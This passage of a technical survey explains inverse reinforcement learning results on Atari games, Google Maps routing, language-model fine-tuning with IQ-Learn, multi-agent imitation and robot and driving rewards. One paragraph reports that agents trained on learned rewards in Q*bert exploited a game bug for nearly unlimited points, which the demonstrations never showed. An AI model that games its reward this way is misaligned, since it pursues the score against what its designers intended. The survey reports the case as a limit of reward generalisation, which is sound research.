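DRASRL, a method from Li, Pan and colleagues, doesn't assume that the demonstrator plays well. It starts with ten games by a half-trained player and trains a network to copy them. It then has the copy play with 2 to 100 per cent of its moves made at random. The reward network learns to give higher totals to games with fewer random moves, on the assumption that random moves make play worse. This way of ranking games comes from an earlier method, D-REX. DRASRL also trains the reward network to give similar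 representations to games with similar shares of random moves, and to score each step in the context of the steps around it.

The researchers masked the on-screen score so that the network couldn't rank games by reading it. They then trained PPO agents on the learned rewards for 50 million frames. The table gives the agents' average true scores.

| Game | Demonstrations, average | Demonstrations, best | New agent, DRASRL | New agent, D-REX |
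|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 744 | 1,092 | 6,157 | 4,675 |
| Breakout | 68 | 230 | 262 | 234 |
| Pong | 15.3 | 20 | 17.8 | 1.3 |
| Q*bert | 788 | 875 | 125,903 | 21,934 |
| Seaquest | 550 | 780 | 995 | 773 |
| Space Invaders | 479 | 880 | 1,641 | 806 |

The new agents beat the average demonstration in all six games and the best one in five. This is good evidence for the learned reward, though the method also relies on the assumption about noise, which doesn't come from the demonstrations alone. Li, Pan and colleagues didn't train the same agents on the true score, so the results don't show how much worse the agents perform with the learned reward.

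In Q*bert, agents trained on either reward found a known bug that gives almost unlimited points. Exploiting the bug raises the true score, so it counts as a success in the table, but there is no evidence in the demonstrations, which averaged 788 points, that the player wanted to do this. The main limit here is how well the reward generalises, because a new agent soon reaches situations that no demonstration covers.

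### Choosing routes in Google Maps

The largest application uses a road map instead of images. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) uses 110 million trips to learn how people choose routes. Each of the 200 million states is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto another segment. Every turn has a reward of zero or less, so the best route is the one with the smallest total penalty.

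Known transitions make this size manageable. A given turn always leads to the same road segment, so Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, can find the best route exactly, without exploring by trial and error.

Barnes and colleagues avoided learning a Q-function because the value of a turn depends on the destination. A table of Q-values for every destination would be 200 million times as large as a table of rewards. The reward for a road segment is the same for every destination, so a program can compute it once, store it, and answer each route request with a fast graph search.

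Their solver, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), combines a shortest-path search with the soft values of the maximum-entropy model:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to give each segment the value of its best route to the destination.
2. Apply H sweeps of soft value iteration, which take account of alternative routes over the next H turns.
3. Predict the driver's next H turns from these soft values, then assume the driver follows the best route.

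Suppose a left turn leaves one route, a right turn leads to a junction with two routes, and all three routes have a total reward of −2. When H is 1, the model compares the best route on each side, so it predicts a right turn half the time. When H is 2, it counts both routes on the right and predicts a right turn two thirds of the time. Setting H to 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than the full maximum-entropy solution.

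A limited horizon also prevents a failure caused by loops. If two loops lead back to the same junction and each has a reward of −0.5, each extra lap multiplies the total weight of the possible routes by 2 × exp(−0.5) = 1.21, so without discounting, the sum over all routes is infinite. Barnes and colleagues saw the full method become unstable in training when rewards came close to zero.

Training the worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread across many. The researchers divided the map into regions to train on in parallel. They also merged segments that had only one exit and split up the largest junctions, and these two changes together made training 2.7 times faster.

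The measure of success is how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the driver took. Worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8 per cent with a system that used travel times and hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the gain was about 24 per cent, but those data came from a smaller area. The next table shows where the gain for cars came from in nine test cities.

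| Reward | Solver | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | Shortest path | 42.7% |
| Linear in road features | RHIP | 45.5% |
| Neural network | RHIP | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus a term for each segment | RHIP | 50.3% |
| Neural network plus a term for each segment | Full maximum entropy | 50.1% |

The separate term for each segment made the most difference, and the choice of solver hardly affected accuracy. These terms can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to send drivers through the gate. But a correction for one road doesn't help with a new one, and rewards learned in one region did worse in others, which limits where the result is useful. Compute was the main limit on training.

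### Language models

Text also has known transitions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. Because each action has only one outcome, IQ-Learn's squared penalty is exact, and training needs no simulator. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses the same property to extract IQ-Learn rewards from expert chip layouts.

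Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn's loss for text as

−log π(a | s) + λ · ( log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )²

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which trains a model to predict each token of an example answer. The expression in brackets is the implicit reward, since log π + V equals Q. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, and raising λ makes each token's probability depend more on the values of the text before and after it.

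Researchers have used IQ-Learn to fine-tune language models with up to 3 billion parameters on summaries, translations and maths problems. It improved the task scores slightly and made the answers more varied. For the largest model in their timing test, one update took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for ordinary fine-tuning. An online version, which also learns from text the model generates, needed another 1.82 seconds to generate that text. This version increased variety further but barely changed the score in the test they ran.

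Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues think this difference is small because a language model can only add tokens and so cannot undo a mistake, whereas the simulated lander in the SQIL tests could fly back to states in the demonstrations. Practice in recovering from errors therefore helps the model less, and the main limit is the compute needed to generate text.

For the online version, the rank correlation between an answer's total reward and standard quality measures was up to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths. For ordinary fine-tuning, the correlations were close to zero. Maths is harder because only the final answer counts towards the score, while the reward adds up over every token.

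In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) recovered a reward and then trained models with it. They prove that ordinary fine-tuning is IQ-Learn without discounting or a penalty, so a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities can serve as rewards. However, log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short answers. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 50 per cent each total −6.9, while twenty total −13.9.

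To correct this, they take the log-probability that the finished model gives each token and subtract the log-probability that a half-trained copy gives it. If the finished model gives a token a probability of 40 per cent and the copy gives it 20 per cent, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. When they changed a pay multiplier in one maths answer from 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward.

The experiments used four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the same 100,000 prompts for fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed. On three sets of test prompts, GPT-4o rated the answers from the models trained with reinforcement learning better than those from the models that were only fine-tuned in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons. Without the subtraction, the figure was 40 to 51 per cent.

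A soft-optimal agent that receives log π as its reward reproduces π, so the gain depends on the subtraction, which the proof doesn't cover. The subtraction makes the reward favour tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may just push the model further in the same direction. Each model also started from the fine-tuned version that supplied its reward. Training a different model on the same reward would be a stronger test of whether the reward generalises.

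### When the actions are too many to list

A language model already has one output for each token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, so a program can add up exp(Q) over all of them. Some action sets are too large for this. A robot arm with seven joints and 11 possible settings for each has 11^7, or about 19 million, combined actions. If the settings are continuous, the arm has infinitely many possible actions, so a program can't list them all.

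The usual solution is a Q-network that takes the action as an extra input and returns a single value. The program can then evaluate any given action, but it can no longer identify the best one directly or calculate the soft value exactly. Garg and colleagues therefore train a second network, the actor, to choose actions, and they estimate the soft value by averaging Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) over actions the actor samples. Training alternates between updating the Q-network and moving the actor closer to the soft-optimal policy.

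An inaccurate actor makes the recovered reward inaccurate. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the exact soft value is 2.31. An actor that still chooses each action half the time gives an estimate of 1.5 + 0.69 = 2.19. With γ at 0.9, the implicit reward for a step that leads to this state is then 0.11 too high. Using IQ-Learn with continuous actions therefore reintroduces some of the solver error it was meant to remove.

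Several agents acting together cause a similar problem, since five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2024) gives each agent its own Q-network, so this example needs only 50 outputs in total. Two further networks combine the agents' values and rewards into team totals. Bui and colleagues prove that the training problem stays convex in the agents' Q-values if the combining networks are convex and their outputs never fall when one agent's value or reward rises. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) instead learns a Q-function for each agent that averages over the other agents' actions.

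Coordination can be harder when agents choose separately. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. In half of the demonstrations both drivers pull to their left, and in the other half both pull to their right. Two agents that copy these frequencies independently will choose the same side only half of the time.

### Robots and cars since 2025

Robots usually have continuous actions, so they need an actor. *RAPID* (2025) trains a camera-guided drone with LS-IQ and soft actor-critic.

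Practice is often scarce on real robots. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) trains robot arms using 64-by-64-pixel camera images and demonstrations that don't record the actions. In a task of putting a mug on a plate, the learner generally begins to succeed after about 120 episodes. That is very few by Atari standards, but a person has to put the objects back by hand after each one, so exploration is the main limit even with small images.

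Some recent driving systems that learn a reward no longer infer it from expert behaviour alone. Despite its name, *IRL-VLA* (2025) is one of them. It trains a network to predict human-designed scores for things such as collisions, traffic lights and staying on the road, then adds up the predicted scores with fixed weights. This makes the reward quick to compute, but the preferences it encodes come from the designers of the scores.

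*DriveReward* (2026) trains a reward model on driving examples labeled for quality. Ordinary recordings contain few failures, so its dataset adds examples of mistakes and different driving styles. The model has a billion parameters, and fine-tuning driving systems with it worked about as well as using hand-written rules.
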